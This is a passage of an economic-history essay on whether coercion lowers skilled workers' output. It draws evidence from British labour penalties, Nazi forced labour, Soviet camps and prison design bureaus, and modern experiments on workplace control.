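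Textiles, iron and coal all employed skilled workers alongside labourers. A puddler, for example, purified iron by stirring it in a furnace and had to judge by eye when it was ready. Britain's industrial employers therefore used criminal penalties in trades that depended on care and judgement. However, the penalties were for leaving, not for spoiling a batch, so a puddler who meant to stay had little reason to fear them while he worked. Employers had more reason to prosecute skilled men, who were harder to replace, but the county figures do not separate puddlers from labourers, so they don't show which workers were taken to court.

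### Whole regimes and single tasks

Emancipation in Russia ended the landlord's power to punish serfs, raise their dues and decide how they spent their time, all within a few years. Even with a perfect estimate of its effect, we could not tell which of these powers had lowered the harvest. The British repeal was narrower, since employers could still watch their workers and dismiss them. But Naidu and Yuchtman measure wages, which can rise because workers do better work or because they can threaten to leave, and their model can explain higher wages without any improvement in the work.

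Skilled workers were also too few for changes in their output to show up in provincial totals. Suppose that blacksmiths produced 2% of a province's output and that freedom made them 20% better at their work. Total output would rise by 0.4%, far too little to detect in Russian statistics of the 1860s. Coercion could therefore have lowered skilled workers' performance a lot, or not at all, without noticeably changing any of these estimates.

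## Forced labour in German war factories

German factories in the Second World War provide more direct evidence on coerced skilled work than Russian harvests or British wages, because employers there compared coerced foreigners with Germans in the same trades. A male concentration camp prisoner in a metalworking plant produced perhaps half as much per hour as a German worker. But he was also starving and often new to the trade, so the gap does not measure the effect of force alone.

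### Who the workers were

Spoerer's *Recent findings on forced labor under the Nazi regime* (2002) estimates that 13.5 million foreign civilians, prisoners of war and camp prisoners worked on German territory during the war, 80 to 90% of them under compulsion. About 2.5 million died. In July 1944, when arms production peaked, more than 5.7 million foreign civilians, 1.9 million prisoners of war and about 400,000 camp prisoners were at work, according to Spoerer's *Zwangsarbeit unter dem Hakenkreuz* (2001). Together they made up nearly 26% of the workforce.

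Spoerer classifies these workers by whether they could leave, whether their complaints had any effect, and whether they were about as likely to survive as German workers. Slovak civilians, whose government was Germany's ally, could leave. French civilians mostly could not, but they had some say over their conditions. Polish and Soviet civilians could neither leave nor influence their conditions. The same was true of camp prisoners and Soviet prisoners of war, who also died at an extremely high rate.

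Pay and food followed the Nazis' racial ranking. According to *Forced Labor in the Third Reich* (Spoerer, 2010), a German or West European skilled worker took home 40 to 50 marks a week, while a Polish or Soviet civilian kept a few marks or less after special taxes and charges for board. The German army let 2 million of its 3.35 million Soviet prisoners starve in the first months of the 1941 campaign, before Hitler decided to use the rest as workers. The Geneva Conventions barred prisoners of war from arms production, but the Nazi Forced Labour Documentation Centre's *Groups of Forced Labourers* notes that Germany followed this rule only for some western soldiers.

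Companies rented camp prisoners from the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the camps, paying 6 marks a day for a skilled prisoner and 4 for an unskilled one. Company employees usually went to the camp and chose prisoners by training and health, so those in the factories were stronger and better qualified than those left behind.

### What employers thought they produced

Only estimates exist of how productive camp prisoners were. In *Did Firms Profit from Concentration Camp Labour?* (2020, translated from a 1999 article), Spoerer collects other historians' estimates, which run from 5% to 70% of a German worker's output, and settles on the ranges below. The last column shows how productive a prisoner had to be to cost the firm no more than a German for the same work. A skilled prisoner cost 6 marks for an 11-hour day, or 0.55 marks an hour, and a skilled German metalworker earned 1.21 marks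 an hour, so the firm broke even at 45%.

| Camp prisoners' work | Output per hour, as a share of a German's | Break-even for the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled metalwork | 40–60% | 45% |
| Semi-skilled metalwork | 40–60% | 36% |
| Unskilled metalwork | 30–50% | 46% |
| Construction | 28–38% | 53–59% |
| Women in metal and electrical plants | probably above break-even | 58–63% |

Taken at face value, the capability tax was about 50% in skilled metalwork, 60% in unskilled metalwork and two-thirds in construction. Fenoaltea's theory predicts the opposite order, with the largest loss in the most skilled work. But treatment also varied with skill. Construction prisoners did heavy labour outdoors in thin coats and on average lived only a few months. Factory prisoners worked indoors, and their employers had a reason to keep them alive because training them took weeks. Spoerer writes that, as a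 rule of thumb, a prisoner's chance of survival rose with the skill the job required.

Several of the people behind these figures had an interest in how productive prisoners appeared. Firms negotiated arms prices with state officials and could justify a higher price by arguing that prisoners worked badly. Construction companies may have had the same motive when they counted a prisoner as a third of a German worker in settling accounts with Organisation Todt, the state building organisation. In 1947 Siemens gave Allied investigators calculations in which camp labour had lost money, but the company was under investigation for using that labour and had reason to deny profiting from it. The SS had an interest in making prisoners look productive, because supplying workers gave it power.

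The German workers in the comparison also varied in how easily they could be disciplined. Companies complained that German women became harder to discipline as the war went on, which would make women prisoners look better by comparison. German men were easier to discipline because those their employers could spare might be sent to the front.

Estimates for prisoners of war are higher. The historian Hans Pfahlmann estimated that they averaged 80% of a German civilian's productivity, but he did not separate nationalities or years. Skilled French prisoners on farms supposedly reached 80 to 90%. Soviet prisoners, who were much worse fed, made up a growing share of the prisoners from 1943, so a single average for the whole war can't be right for both groups.

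Private firms sought camp prisoners despite their low productivity. Spoerer finds 18 well-documented cases in which a firm took the initiative in getting them, and only one in which the authorities probably forced a firm to take them. By 1944 there were hardly any Germans left to hire, so a manager who wanted to keep his machines running had little reason to care whether a German would have done the job twice as fast.

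### Food, money and training

The best evidence on causes comes from food, because employers sometimes changed it while leaving the rest of the regime in place. By 1943 the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Occupational Physiology and its industrial clients had found in preliminary experiments that the output of Soviet prisoners of war rose by a larger percentage than their rations. This may be because the body needs much of a ration just to stay alive. For example, if a man needs 1,600 calories a day to survive and receives 2,000, he has 400 left for work. Raising his ration by 20%, to 2,400, doubles that to 800.

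Some people on the factory floor had reached a similar conclusion. In early 1942 August Grollius, a foreman at the arms maker Krupp, complained about the food his Russian workers received. In his letter, which appears in the Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume IX*, he argued that more or less satisfied people would meet the production targets. He also asked a colleague for a ladle so that he could share the food out better. Appealing to production was probably the safest way to ask for more food in a Nazi arms company, so he may have written out of pity as much as from observation.

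By the same arithmetic, cutting the food of people who fall behind makes them fall further behind. Germany tried this on Italian soldiers interned after Italy changed sides in 1943. Many arrived already ill and malnourished, and their overseers mistook their weakness for laziness. According to the Nazi Forced Labour Documentation Centre's *Orders and letters*, "performance rations" were supposed to make them work harder, but weakened them further and reduced their output. In the example above, cutting the ration by 10% removes half of the energy available for work, so a man who misses his target one week is less able to meet it the next.

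Camp money did little to raise output among prisoners who could not buy food with it. IG Farben, a chemical company, was building a plant at Monowitz, next to Auschwitz, where prisoners did as little as they could to save their strength. In 1943 it began to reward above-average work with camp money, which bought stationery, tooth powder and cigarette papers, but not food. Output did not rise as the company had hoped. Late in 1944, representatives of the region's chemical companies said openly that performance depended on food, not money, and decided to tie rations to output. This would have kept stronger prisoners alive at the expense of weaker ones, but the Red Army reached Auschwitz shortly after the decision.

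The failure at Monowitz is therefore poor evidence against rewards in general. *Fordism and Unfree Labour* (Hachtmann, 2010) describes other camps where prisoners could exchange their certificates for extra food, although some women prisoners refused on principle to redeem theirs. The larger bonuses went to Kapos, prisoners whom the SS put in charge of others, when their group met its piecework quota. Kapos had a personal reason to push the others to work faster, even though those prisoners gained almost nothing from it.

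Inexperience accounted for another part of the gap, and that part shrank where prisoners lived long enough to learn the work. Spoerer points to the impressive progress of women prisoners at the Henschel aircraft works. At Monowitz, IG Farben insisted that no more than 5% of its prisoners be off sick, and the SS sent the ill back to Auschwitz in exchange for others. Between 23,000 and 30,000 of the about 35,000 people who passed through Monowitz died, so few can have had time to become good at any job.

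### Taking the skill out of the work

Managers also redesigned jobs to require less skill and be easier to monitor. In October 1943 William Werner, an expert on aircraft engines at the car maker Auto Union, told Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, that engine assembly still relied too much on craftsmanship. This let workers slip away or take breaks, and Werner expected the problem to grow with the number of foreign workers. On an American-style assembly line, one person leaving would stop everyone's work, and the overseers would know whom to punish. Like the lead hoer in a cotton gang, the moving line set a pace and exposed anyone who fell behind.

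Many of the prisoners in aircraft and engine plants repeated a few movements, because managers had divided craftsmen's jobs into tasks that did not require a craftsman. Their productivity figures are therefore weak evidence of how well craftsmen work under threat.

Opel, whose factories were the most advanced in the German car industry, decided not to use camp prisoners, mainly because it feared they would make production less efficient. Hachtmann thinks prisoner labour led more factories to adopt simple assembly lines but delayed the next step, automation.

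Surveillance also required many staff. BMW's internal security staff grew by a third when it took on prisoners, and planners of rocket production wanted one guard for every five prisoners. If five prisoners did the work of two and a half Germans, and the guard could have taken a factory job instead, the net gain was the work of one and a half Germans. Firms often could not find enough guards. The SS bore much of the cost of guarding, so a company's own accounts would have understated it.

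### Rockets at Mittelwerk

Careless work matters more in a rocket than in most factory products, because one bad part can destroy it. After British bombers hit the army's research centre at Peenemünde in August 1943, the government moved assembly of the V-2, a ballistic missile, into tunnels near Nordhausen. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's encyclopedia entry *Mittelbau Main Camp* describes how Albert Speer's armaments ministry set up a state company, Mittelwerk, to run the plant. Germany had too few skilled workers of its own, so it used skilled prisoners. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, in *Slave Labor Built V-Weapons*, puts the number of prisoners at about 60,000, of whom some 20,000 died.

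The production lines had about two prisoners for each German worker. Subterranea Britannica's *Nordhausen V2 Factory and Dora Concentration Camp* explains that German engineers ran the workshops, and that wounded or sick soldiers served as inspectors. The rockets moved through the tunnel on rail bogies, and workers added parts at each stage. At the end, a crane stood each rocket upright in a hall more than 50 feet high, with inspection scaffolds on several levels along one side. The prisoners worked twelve-hour shifts and went months without going outside. At first they had to carry many components by hand, though these were often too heavy for them.

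Spoerer reports that prisoners at Mittelwerk formed an international resistance organisation and sabotaged production, and that many V-1 flying bombs and V-2 rockets never reached their targets. It is unclear how much sabotage contributed to these failures, because they could have had other causes. The weapons were new, and Hachtmann lists immature technology and constantly changing programmes among the general obstacles to German mass production. An exhausted prisoner in the eleventh hour of a shift could also ruin a part by accident, and an inspector could not tell whether the damage was deliberate.

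Counts of sabotage have the same problem. Shortly after the war, a former official of the Nazi security police estimated that foreigners had committed about 6,800 acts of sabotage a year. That is less than one act per thousand workers, based on the 8 million foreign workers of mid-1944. Spoerer concludes that sabotage was far rarer than the police had feared. But the police could count only the sabotage they recognised, and the most successful sabotage would have passed for an accident. Survivors often spoke of the opportunities for sabotage on assembly lines, but they may have had a reason to stress this, since many returning workers were accused at home of collaborating. The official's estimate and the survivors' accounts could each be far from the true level.

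Punishment also works less well when overseers have trouble telling sabotage from error. Suppose that exhaustion and inexperience spoil 50 parts in every 1,000, and saboteurs spoil another 5. Overseers who punish workers for every bad part would punish ten honest mistakes for every act of sabotage, much as the master in Dari-Mattiacci's model punishes slaves who have done their work.

### Force and hunger

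French prisoners of war were also captives, but they ate much better than camp prisoners and faced far less violence. If the French on farms worked at 80 to 90% of the German rate, then captivity, together with an unfamiliar language and workplace, lowered their output by 10 to 20%. Skilled camp prisoners in metalwork worked at about 50% of the German rate. The further gap of 30 to 40 points would then come mainly from the starvation, exhaustion and terror of the camps. The comparison is crude because it sets farms against factories, and both figures are guesses.

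Hunger was probably the largest cause of the prisoners' lower output. More food raised output while the guards and the threats stayed the same, and camp money that could not buy food did little to raise it. Inexperience mattered most in a prisoner's first weeks in a factory, but it explains less of the gap in heavy digging, where prisoners did worst. Late deliveries and air raids also held up Germans in the same building, so they should explain little of the gap unless a manager compared his prisoners' output with what Germans had produced in peacetime.

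The effect of terror is much harder to isolate, because guards usually gave the least food to the people they beat most. Guards treated women prisoners less brutally, and these women came closer to the output of German women, but they also worked indoors more. This evidence doesn't show whether fear makes a well-fed craftsman work worse.

The capability tax holds food and other resources equal, so it excludes any part of the gap caused by a general food shortage. If an overseer withheld food because a prisoner had missed his quota, the effect counts towards the tax because the hunger was a punishment.

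## Labour camps and prison research bureaus in the Soviet Union

The effects of fear and hunger on skilled work are easier to separate in Stalin's Soviet Union than in wartime Germany. The Soviet security police, best known as the NKVD, fed camp labourers badly but gave some imprisoned engineers decent food and warm rooms in special design bureaus, where the engineers worked on bombers, engines and secret telephones.

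### Supervision in the camps

Soviet leaders hoped that close supervision would make prisoners as productive as free workers, while the state paid for little more than their subsistence, according to Gregory's *An Introduction to the Economics of the Gulag*. It opens a volume of studies based on the archives of the Gulag, the administration that ran the camps. By the early 1950s there were about 2.5 million prisoners, who made up around 2% of the Soviet workforce but about a fifth of its construction workers.

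The number of guards per 100 prisoners rose from 5.6 in 1941 to 10.2 in 1953. Many guards were prisoners, who cost less than free guards, but guard duty kept them from other work, such as laying track. Guarding also interfered with construction, because workers needed to move between tasks, and the more they moved, the harder it was to prevent escapes.

The most detailed evidence comes from Norilsk, an Arctic mining complex that was producing a quarter of Soviet nickel by 1954. Prisoners had the same output norms as civilian workers in their industry, and workers who far exceeded their norms were officially called Stakhanovites. Borodkin and Ertz report in *Coercion versus Motivation* that about 32% of free workers at Norilsk were Stakhanovites in 1943, against 18% of prisoners. These figures allow only a rough comparison, and the paper does not estimate how much a prisoner there produced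 relative to a free worker.

This gap does not measure a capability tax, because the two groups did different jobs. Managers gave prisoners the most gruelling work, especially in construction, where 30% of free workers but only 3 to 5% of prisoners held engineering or technical posts. Most of the free workers were not really free either. The camp's director reported in 1950 that about 20,000 of his 25,000 free workers were former convicts, exiles or deported settlers, and many of them could not legally leave the town.

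Comparisons between prisoners and free workers elsewhere have a selection problem. The Gulag hired out hundreds of thousands of prisoners to civilian ministries, and Gregory notes that it preferred to send women, older people and the unskilled. A factory director who compared these prisoners with his own staff would have underestimated what prisoners in general could do.

As on the cotton plantations, force extracted more work partly by increasing working time. The plan for 1942 called for Norilsk's production workers to work 317 days, but they averaged 349, which left them about a day and a half off each month.

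The output records are also unreliable. Prisoners practised *tufta*, or pretending to work, and administrators fought it constantly. According to Norilsk's own records, some figures for completed work were false. In a camp, a brigade's rations depended on its recorded output, its leader got better food and clothing for good results, and the director had a plan to meet. All of them could gain from an inflated figure, unlike a cotton planter, who weighed baskets because he wanted to know the true weight. Watching the prisoners more closely would therefore not necessarily have produced accurate figures.

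Recorded death rates may also be unreliable. David-Fox (2016), in *From Bounded to Juxtapositional*, describes evidence from the historian Golfo Alexopoulos that camps released many dying prisoners to reduce recorded mortality. Historians disagree about how many deaths the records miss. *Illness and Inhumanity in Stalin's Gulag* (2018), a review of Alexopoulos's later book, objects that she supports her main claims with indirect or misinterpreted evidence.

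Norilsk was also an unusual camp. Doctors rejected unfit prisoners before the journey north, and recorded mortality there averaged 5.5% a year in 1942 and 1943, compared with 25% across all camps. Ertz (2007), in *Forced Labour in Noril'sk*, calls it atypical and finds that officials there treated prisoners above all as an economic resource. Its managers therefore had more reason than most camp managers to find out what made prisoners work well.

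### Bread, wages and shorter sentences

Camp managers combined force with rewards almost from the start, though some of the rewards gave prisoners little or nothing extra. In 1937 managers moved 400 grams of bread from the basic ration to "bonus bread", which they issued instead of cash to prisoners who exceeded their norms. A prisoner who earned the full bonus ate no more than before, while one who missed it went hungry. Managers had to be cautious with ration cuts because they could backfire, as they did in Germany.

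Cash bonuses averaged about two roubles a day per working prisoner, and managers often paid less than planned to cut costs. In 1942 an imprisoned engineer named Gayevsky proposed an improvement that saved 185,100 roubles. He received 100 roubles, a note in his file and the right to eat engineers' meals, which seem to have mattered more to him than the money.

A shorter sentence was worth much more to prisoners. During the 1930s, those who exceeded their norms could earn two or more days off their terms for each day of such work. The incentive worked, but the best prisoners were leaving after a half or a third of their sentences, so Lavrenti Beria, who headed the NKVD from 1938, abolished the credits in 1939.

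Norilsk began using credits again in May 1950. Within weeks, its managers complained that the standard scale required superhuman effort in the Arctic. Even the best miners could exceed their norms by only 25 to 30%, and engineers in the metal shops had no individual norms. The director, V. S. Zverev, introduced a more generous scale before Moscow approved it.

| Prisoner | What earned the top credit of three days |
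|---|---|
| Miner | Exceeding the monthly norm by at least 21% |
| Other worker | Exceeding the monthly norm by at least 36% |
| Engineer | Meeting the plan and all targets for unit cost, productivity, use of materials and accidents |

The rule for engineers fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, because an engineer could not earn the full credit by raising output at the expense of safety or materials. The rule's weakness was that it depended on collective results, which one engineer could do little to change.

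The state began paying prisoners official wages in 1950. At Norilsk in 1952, wages averaged about 225 roubles a month in cash, roughly 15% of what civilians earned in comparable jobs, although prisoners also got food and housing. That year, inspectors concluded that wages had given most prisoners a major incentive to produce more. The camp's deputy director wrote that skilled workers in particular had become much more efficient.

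This suggests, but does not establish, that force alone had failed to get skilled prisoners' best work. Wages and credits began in the same year, so either could have caused the improvement. Skilled prisoners also had more to gain from wages, since 274 prisoners averaged over 1,000 roubles a month while more than 5,000 earned under 75. Their stronger response may therefore reflect larger rewards rather than the nature of their work. The reform also added rewards while keeping the guards, so it does not show what removing force would have done.

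*Forced Labour and the Need for Motivation* (Borodkin and Ertz, 2005) finds that administrators across the camp system, not only at Norilsk, combined force with material incentives, even though they could use force more freely than any other Soviet employer.

### The camps as a threat to everyone else

*In the shadow of the Gulag* (Miller and Smith, 2015) argues that the camps' main economic effect was on people outside them. Because free workers feared the camps, the state could pay them less and invest the difference, and it could have done so even if the prisoners had produced nothing.

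In the simplest version of their model, a person either works or idles, and the state sends any idler it catches to a camp for good. Let *e* be the burden of working and *v* the value of life in a camp, meaning what a prisoner consumes minus the burden of hard labour. Let *q* be the yearly rate at which the state catches idlers and *r* the yearly rate at which people discount the future. The lowest wage that keeps people working is

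*e* + *v* + *re* ÷ *q*

The table assumes that *e* is 100 and *r* is 10%.

| Situation | *v* | *q* | Lowest wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild camps, good supervision | 0 | 0.5 | 120 |
| Harsh camps, good supervision | −50 | 0.5 | 70 |
| Harsh camps, poor supervision | −50 | 0.1 | 150 |

Making the camps worse by 50 lowers the wage by 50. The resulting wage of 70 does not cover the burden of the work, so people would stop working if they safely could. With poor supervision, the state has to pay more than twice as much. Miller and Smith think this helps explain a policy change under Stalin, whose government first attacked managers and engineers as class enemies, then restored their authority in 1931 and 1932 because it needed them to supervise everyone else.

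Hard-to-monitor work is expensive in this model, however terrible the camps are. If the state would catch an idle scientist only once in fifty years on average, the last term of the formula rises from 20 to 500. The model also assumes that a worker who tries always does the job properly, which rules out the possibility that fear makes the work itself worse.

Arresting innocent people also weakens the threat, because hard work no longer guarantees safety. If the police also arrest one in twenty diligent workers each year, *r* in the formula becomes *r* + 0.05, and the wage in the second row rises from 70 to 80. Miller and Smith therefore argue that the enormous number of random arrests had a political purpose: Stalin used them to stay in power because the Soviet system had no legitimate process for choosing a successor.

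The state threatened workers with prosecution for much less than persistent idleness. Sokolov's *Forced Labor in Soviet Industry* describes a June 1940 law that made it a crime to leave a job without permission or arrive more than twenty minutes late. That year courts convicted almost 1.8 million people of lateness or absence, most of whom kept their jobs on reduced pay. Courts also imprisoned about 312,000 people for two to four months for quitting without permission.

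The law did keep people in their jobs. The share of iron and steel workers who left each month fell from 6.6% before it passed to 1.9% by the end of 1940. But about two-thirds of the earlier departures were dismissals for idleness, so part of the fall may have come from managers sending people to court instead of firing them. Managers also hid absences when they wanted to keep a worker. None of this shows whether people worked better. As well as using threats, the government raised wages in 1940, by 28% for engineers and technicians and 11% for iron and steel workers.

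### Engineers in prison

The security police first tried a prison design bureau in 1930, when they put Leonid Ramzin, an expert on boilers, to work with other convicted engineers. They opened many more bureaus after the mass arrests of 1937 and 1938. Russians called these bureaus *sharashki*, and their prisoners included aircraft designers, rocket engineers, chemists and mathematicians.

The Soviet police arrested some specialists in order to use their skills. According to David-Fox, the historian Asif Siddiqi finds that the police targeted scientists and engineers in useful professions because forced labour looked so cheap. They "recruited" geologists for mining projects by arresting them. This is close to Acemoglu and Wolitzky's prediction that people are more likely to be coerced if they have a skill the captor can use. But the police also shot many experts, which is hard to explain if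 the aim was to collect expertise. They included Georgy Langemak, who had helped design the rockets that the Red Army later fired from its Katyusha launchers.

Lateral's *Science in the Sharashki*, a popular account, quotes the linguist Lev Kopelev, who worked in a sharashka, on how the police prepared people for it. Interrogators beat a prisoner until he felt that they could do anything to him, then offered him ten years in a place with sheets on the bed, better food than many free people had, and interesting work. After that, a bureau looked like a reward, and one he could lose, because the police could send him to a mine at any time.

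Andrei Tupolev was the Soviet Union's leading aircraft designer when the police arrested him in October 1937. After more than a year in custody, he was running a team of fellow prisoners in Central Design Bureau 29, which the NKVD later housed in his former workplace in Moscow. Prisoners slept in the building, worked alongside free staff, and signed drawings with a number instead of a name. Several teams were each developing an aircraft.

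Tupolev could still disagree with his captors. Beria wanted a four-engined dive bomber that could fly to Germany at high altitude. Leonid Kerber, an engineer imprisoned with Tupolev, recalled in his memoirs that Tupolev thought the idea unsound, argued against it, and won approval for a smaller twin-engined bomber, which became the Tu-2. Few other prisoners had a reputation like his to protect them. But he also had a practical reason to object. The police could have called a failed aircraft sabotage, and he could not have hidden its faults once a pilot tried to fly it.

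The speech-encryption work at Marfino, on the edge of Moscow, was harder to judge. From the late 1940s, prisoners there tried to build a telephone that would let Stalin talk without eavesdroppers understanding him. Alexander Solzhenitsyn, the future novelist, helped to measure how many spoken syllables a listener at the other end could make out, which gave the overseers a score for clarity. They had no such test of secrecy, because a failure to break the encryption in Moscow did not prove that American codebreakers would fail too.

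Kopelev's research at Marfino was even harder to check. The police gave him a recording of a man who had telephoned the American embassy about Soviet atomic spying, and recordings of suspects, and asked him to identify the caller. The science of voice recognition hardly existed. If he had named the wrong man, the police might never have found out, because the courts regularly convicted innocent people.

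Prisoners in the bureaus could earn their freedom through successful work. Vladimir Petlyakov, who led another aircraft team, was freed in 1940, and Tupolev in 1941. At a bureau in Kazan, where prisoners improved aircraft engines and built small rocket engines to boost existing planes, their best hope of release was a successful invention. Rewarding success with release suits work in which capable people often fail. The state also lost less by freeing designers than the camps had lost by freeing labourers. A freed labourer could leave for an easier job, but a freed designer usually wanted to keep designing, and the state was the only employer of aircraft designers. Many bureau workers were eventually freed and kept the same jobs, going home at the end of the day.

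### The projects and people missing from the record

Lateral calls the bureaus a stunning success, citing an NKVD report that listed twenty completed weapons projects, twelve of which went into mass production. That rate of 60% would be extraordinary for any weapons laboratory, but the NKVD chose which projects to list. If the prisoners had also begun forty projects that failed, the rate would have been 20%.

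The main projects at Tupolev's bureau give a fairer sample, because they include the failures.

| Team leader | Aircraft | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Petlyakov | High-altitude fighter, later converted into the Pe-2 dive bomber | More than 11,000 built |
| Andrei Tupolev | Tu-2 bomber | More than 2,000 built |
| Vladimir Myasishchev | Long-range, high-altitude bomber | Prototype only |
| Dmitry Tomashevich | Fighter | Prototype only |

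Two mass-produced aircraft out of four is still a good record, and the Pe-2 was among the most important Soviet aircraft of the war. This record is strong evidence that people can do excellent engineering in prison. It counts against Fenoaltea's theory that fear ruins careful work, unless the engineers were not very frightened while they worked, which is possible. They had decent food and absorbing problems, and after June 1941 many of them badly wanted to help defeat Germany. Shevyrin similarly finds in *Unknown Pages of Scientists 'Courts Special Design Offices* that imprisoned scientists in the Molotov region, in the Urals, kept their creativity and produced important wartime inventions.

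Counting only the bureaus also leaves out most of the harm. If the police arrest ten engineers, shoot three, send four to cut timber and put three in a design bureau, where they work at 90% of their former level, the capability tax inside the bureau is 10%. But the ten engineers together do the engineering work of 2.7 people, a loss of 73%. Such waste occurred at Norilsk, where Beria complained in 1940 that only 623 of the 1,200 specialists were working in their own fields and ordered the camp to use all of them. When war came, the managers removed prisoners from senior positions, but from 1943 they began to use political prisoners as specialists again.

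The police arrested Sergei Korolev, who later directed the Soviet space programme, in 1938. He nearly died at a gold mine in Kolyma, in the far north-east, before they moved him to Tupolev's bureau in 1940 and then to Kazan. In the early 1930s, Soviet engineers had been only about two years behind the Germans in testing liquid-fuelled rockets. By the time Korolev was released in 1944, Germany was about to fire V-2s at London, while he had spent the war on rocket boosters that never entered regular service. His arrest cannot explain the whole gap, since Germany also spent far more on long-range rockets. But a list of what the bureaus completed would not show these lost years.

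Rewarding success with release may also have discouraged ambitious projects. Suppose a prisoner can choose between an engine improvement that has an 80% chance of working and a new kind of engine that has a 20% chance but would be worth ten times as much. The new engine is worth two and a half times as much on average, but a prisoner who wants to go home will choose the improvement because it is more likely to get him released. In practice the police assigned most of the work, so prisoners had few such choices, and a country at war had other good reasons to prefer quick improvements.

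Scientists on the atomic bomb project were not prisoners, but they worked in closed cities under Beria and may have been similarly cautious. The bomb they tested in 1949 closely followed an American design passed on by the spy Klaus Fuchs, although they were already developing a lighter and more powerful bomb, which they tested successfully in 1951. They may have copied the American design out of fear, because it was known to work, but copying it was also the fastest way to get a bomb.

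Fear affected managers' decisions too. *Accumulation and Labor Coercion Under Late Stalinism* (Gregory and Harrison, 2004) argues that an atmosphere of coercion made errors in allocating labour and capital more likely. Officials tried to protect themselves through personal connections, which Stalin's circle often took as evidence of disloyalty and met with more repression. Gregory and Harrison think the economy did better once Stalin's successors used less coercion. Much else changed after Stalin died in 1953, so this is a judgement about a whole period rather than a measurement of coercion's effect.

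### Choosing a comparison

Whether the bureaus were good at research depends on whom one compares them with. Free Soviet designers built good aircraft in the same years. Sergei Ilyushin's team produced the Il-2 attack aircraft and Alexander Yakovlev's produced a series of successful fighters, so imprisoning engineers was clearly not necessary. But comparing prisoners with these designers could understate the harm of coercion, because the free designers knew what had happened to Tupolev and worked under threat too. If terror lowered everyone's performance by 30% and imprisonment took away another 5%, the comparison would show only the 5%. Even that loss could be hidden, because the police had arrested some of the best engineers in the country.

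Comparing the same people before arrest, in custody and after release removes differences in talent. But Korolev's later success can't be credited to freedom alone. He worked on boosters in prison and launched the first satellite thirteen years after his release, by which time he also had captured German technology, thousands of staff and a government that wanted missiles. Tupolev's release in July 1941 might have allowed the best comparison, because he was still working on the same bomber. However, the German invasion forced his bureau to move to Siberia that summer, which disrupted the work far more than his release could have helped it.

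A comparison with foreign rivals would include the effect of terror on the whole country. Harrison, in a chapter of *Guns and Rubles*, judges that the Soviet defence industry was always close to the world's forefront. This means terror did not make advanced engineering impossible. It could still have done harm, which the state could have offset by giving weapons first claim on money, materials and talent, and by learning from foreign designs. If a Soviet bureau needed twice as many engineers as an American one to build an equally good aircraft, the capability tax would still be 50%.

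### Medical research in the camps

Prisoners were assigned to develop aircraft and telephones, and their overseers wanted the products to work. Medical research in the camps was different, because honest findings could embarrass the people in charge. Solzhenitsyn's novel *The First Circle*, based on the Marfino sharashka, or prison research bureau, made the sharashka famous as a place where informants and violence corrupted research. The Munk School's *Medical Investigations in Stalin's Gulag* (2011) describes archival evidence that research also took place far outside the sharashki, in camps across the Far North.

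*Medical Research in Stalin's Gulag* (2016) uses these archives to examine research by and on prisoners in the camps' laboratories. It finds that this research was apparently not lethal in the way Nazi medicine was, but was not entirely benign either. It mainly argues that the camps distorted the science, because administrators forced scientists to produce work the administrators liked, and so the scientists kept silent about the mass starvation and forced labour around them.

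Research from the Soviet camps and prison bureaus is the closest historical evidence on whether coerced researchers tell the truth, and it suggests that they can mislead without inventing anything. A camp doctor studying pellagra, a disease caused by a lack of vitamin B3, might for example count the cases correctly, give half of his patients yeast, and accurately report that they improved, but leave out that all of them were starving. Every number in his paper would be true, but readers would wrongly conclude that the camp needed yeast rather than food.

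The silence probably did not mislead the Gulag's leaders. Their health department collected mortality figures, doctors classified prisoners by how much work they could still do, and Gregory finds the administration's internal reports surprisingly frank about its weaknesses. The reports could be frank because they were secret and the leaders needed the information. The physiologists who told German firms that better-fed prisoners worked harder were in a similar position, since their clients wanted the output. Coercion in the Soviet camps may therefore have suppressed only the findings that administrators had no use for or did not want outsiders to read.

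Soviet censorship outside the camps also contributed to this silence. A free doctor could not have published an article on starvation in the camps either. Free biologists also had to produce work that pleased the state, especially after 1948, when it backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko and banned the teaching of genetics. To isolate the effect of the camps, a historian would have to compare papers by imprisoned and free doctors on the same politically harmless illness. If the prisoners' papers were less candid, captivity itself had made the doctors more cautious, but if they were just as candid, the distortion came from the subject and from Soviet censorship.

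How soon a falsehood would be discovered partly explains the difference between the aircraft and the medical papers. If Tupolev had assured Beria that the four-engined dive bomber would work, the first test flights could have proved him wrong within a couple of years. A doctor who left starvation out of a paper on pellagra faced no such test, and historians could not compare his paper with the camp's records until the archives opened decades later.

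## Supervision and freedom among today's officials, employees and scientists

Unlike Soviet prisoners, today's civil servants, shop managers and professors can resign, so studies of them come closer to showing how surveillance and restriction affect people who are not held by force. Employers can also choose at random whom to supervise, which removes most of the selection problem. Some of it remains because people who hate being watched may have left before a study begins, which would make supervision look less harmful than it is.

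### A minimum in the laboratory

Falk and Kosfeld (2006) used a game to test whether control makes people less willing to help. They paired students, one as principal and one as agent, and gave the agent 120 points and the principal none. The agent chose how many points to hand over, and the principal received double that number. Before the agent chose, the principal decided whether to set a minimum. A selfish agent would hand over nothing without a minimum and exactly the minimum with one, so a principal who expects selfishness should always set one.

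Most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum. When the principal could require at least 10 points, agents gave an average of 23 if left free and 17.5 if controlled, a fall of 24%. When the minimum was 5, the average fell by about half, from 25 to 12. Most principals seem to have expected this, since only 29% chose to impose the minimum of 10. Falk and Kosfeld attribute the fall to agents feeling distrusted.

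A required minimum can make selfish agents give more and generous agents give less, and the average combines both effects. Suppose that four agents out of ten are selfish and would give nothing, while the other six would freely give 30 points each, for an average of 18. A minimum of 10 makes each selfish agent give 10. If the generous agents respond by cutting their gifts to 20, the average falls to 16, but if they cut them only to 25, it rises to 19. The result also depends on the share of selfish agents, so the same resentment can leave the average lower in one group and higher in another.

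Later experiments also found this resentment, but it usually did less harm. FORRT's replication database entry *The Hidden Costs of Control* lists one replication, with a mixed outcome. In that replication, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the game four times with 476 people. Some agents again gave less when controlled, but this loss was usually smaller than the gain from imposing the minimum on the others. The harm also disappears when the minimum binds both sides, presumably because it no longer singles anyone out as untrustworthy. In one online experiment with a real task, control by a human employer raised performance even at its strictest, while the same control by an algorithm did not.

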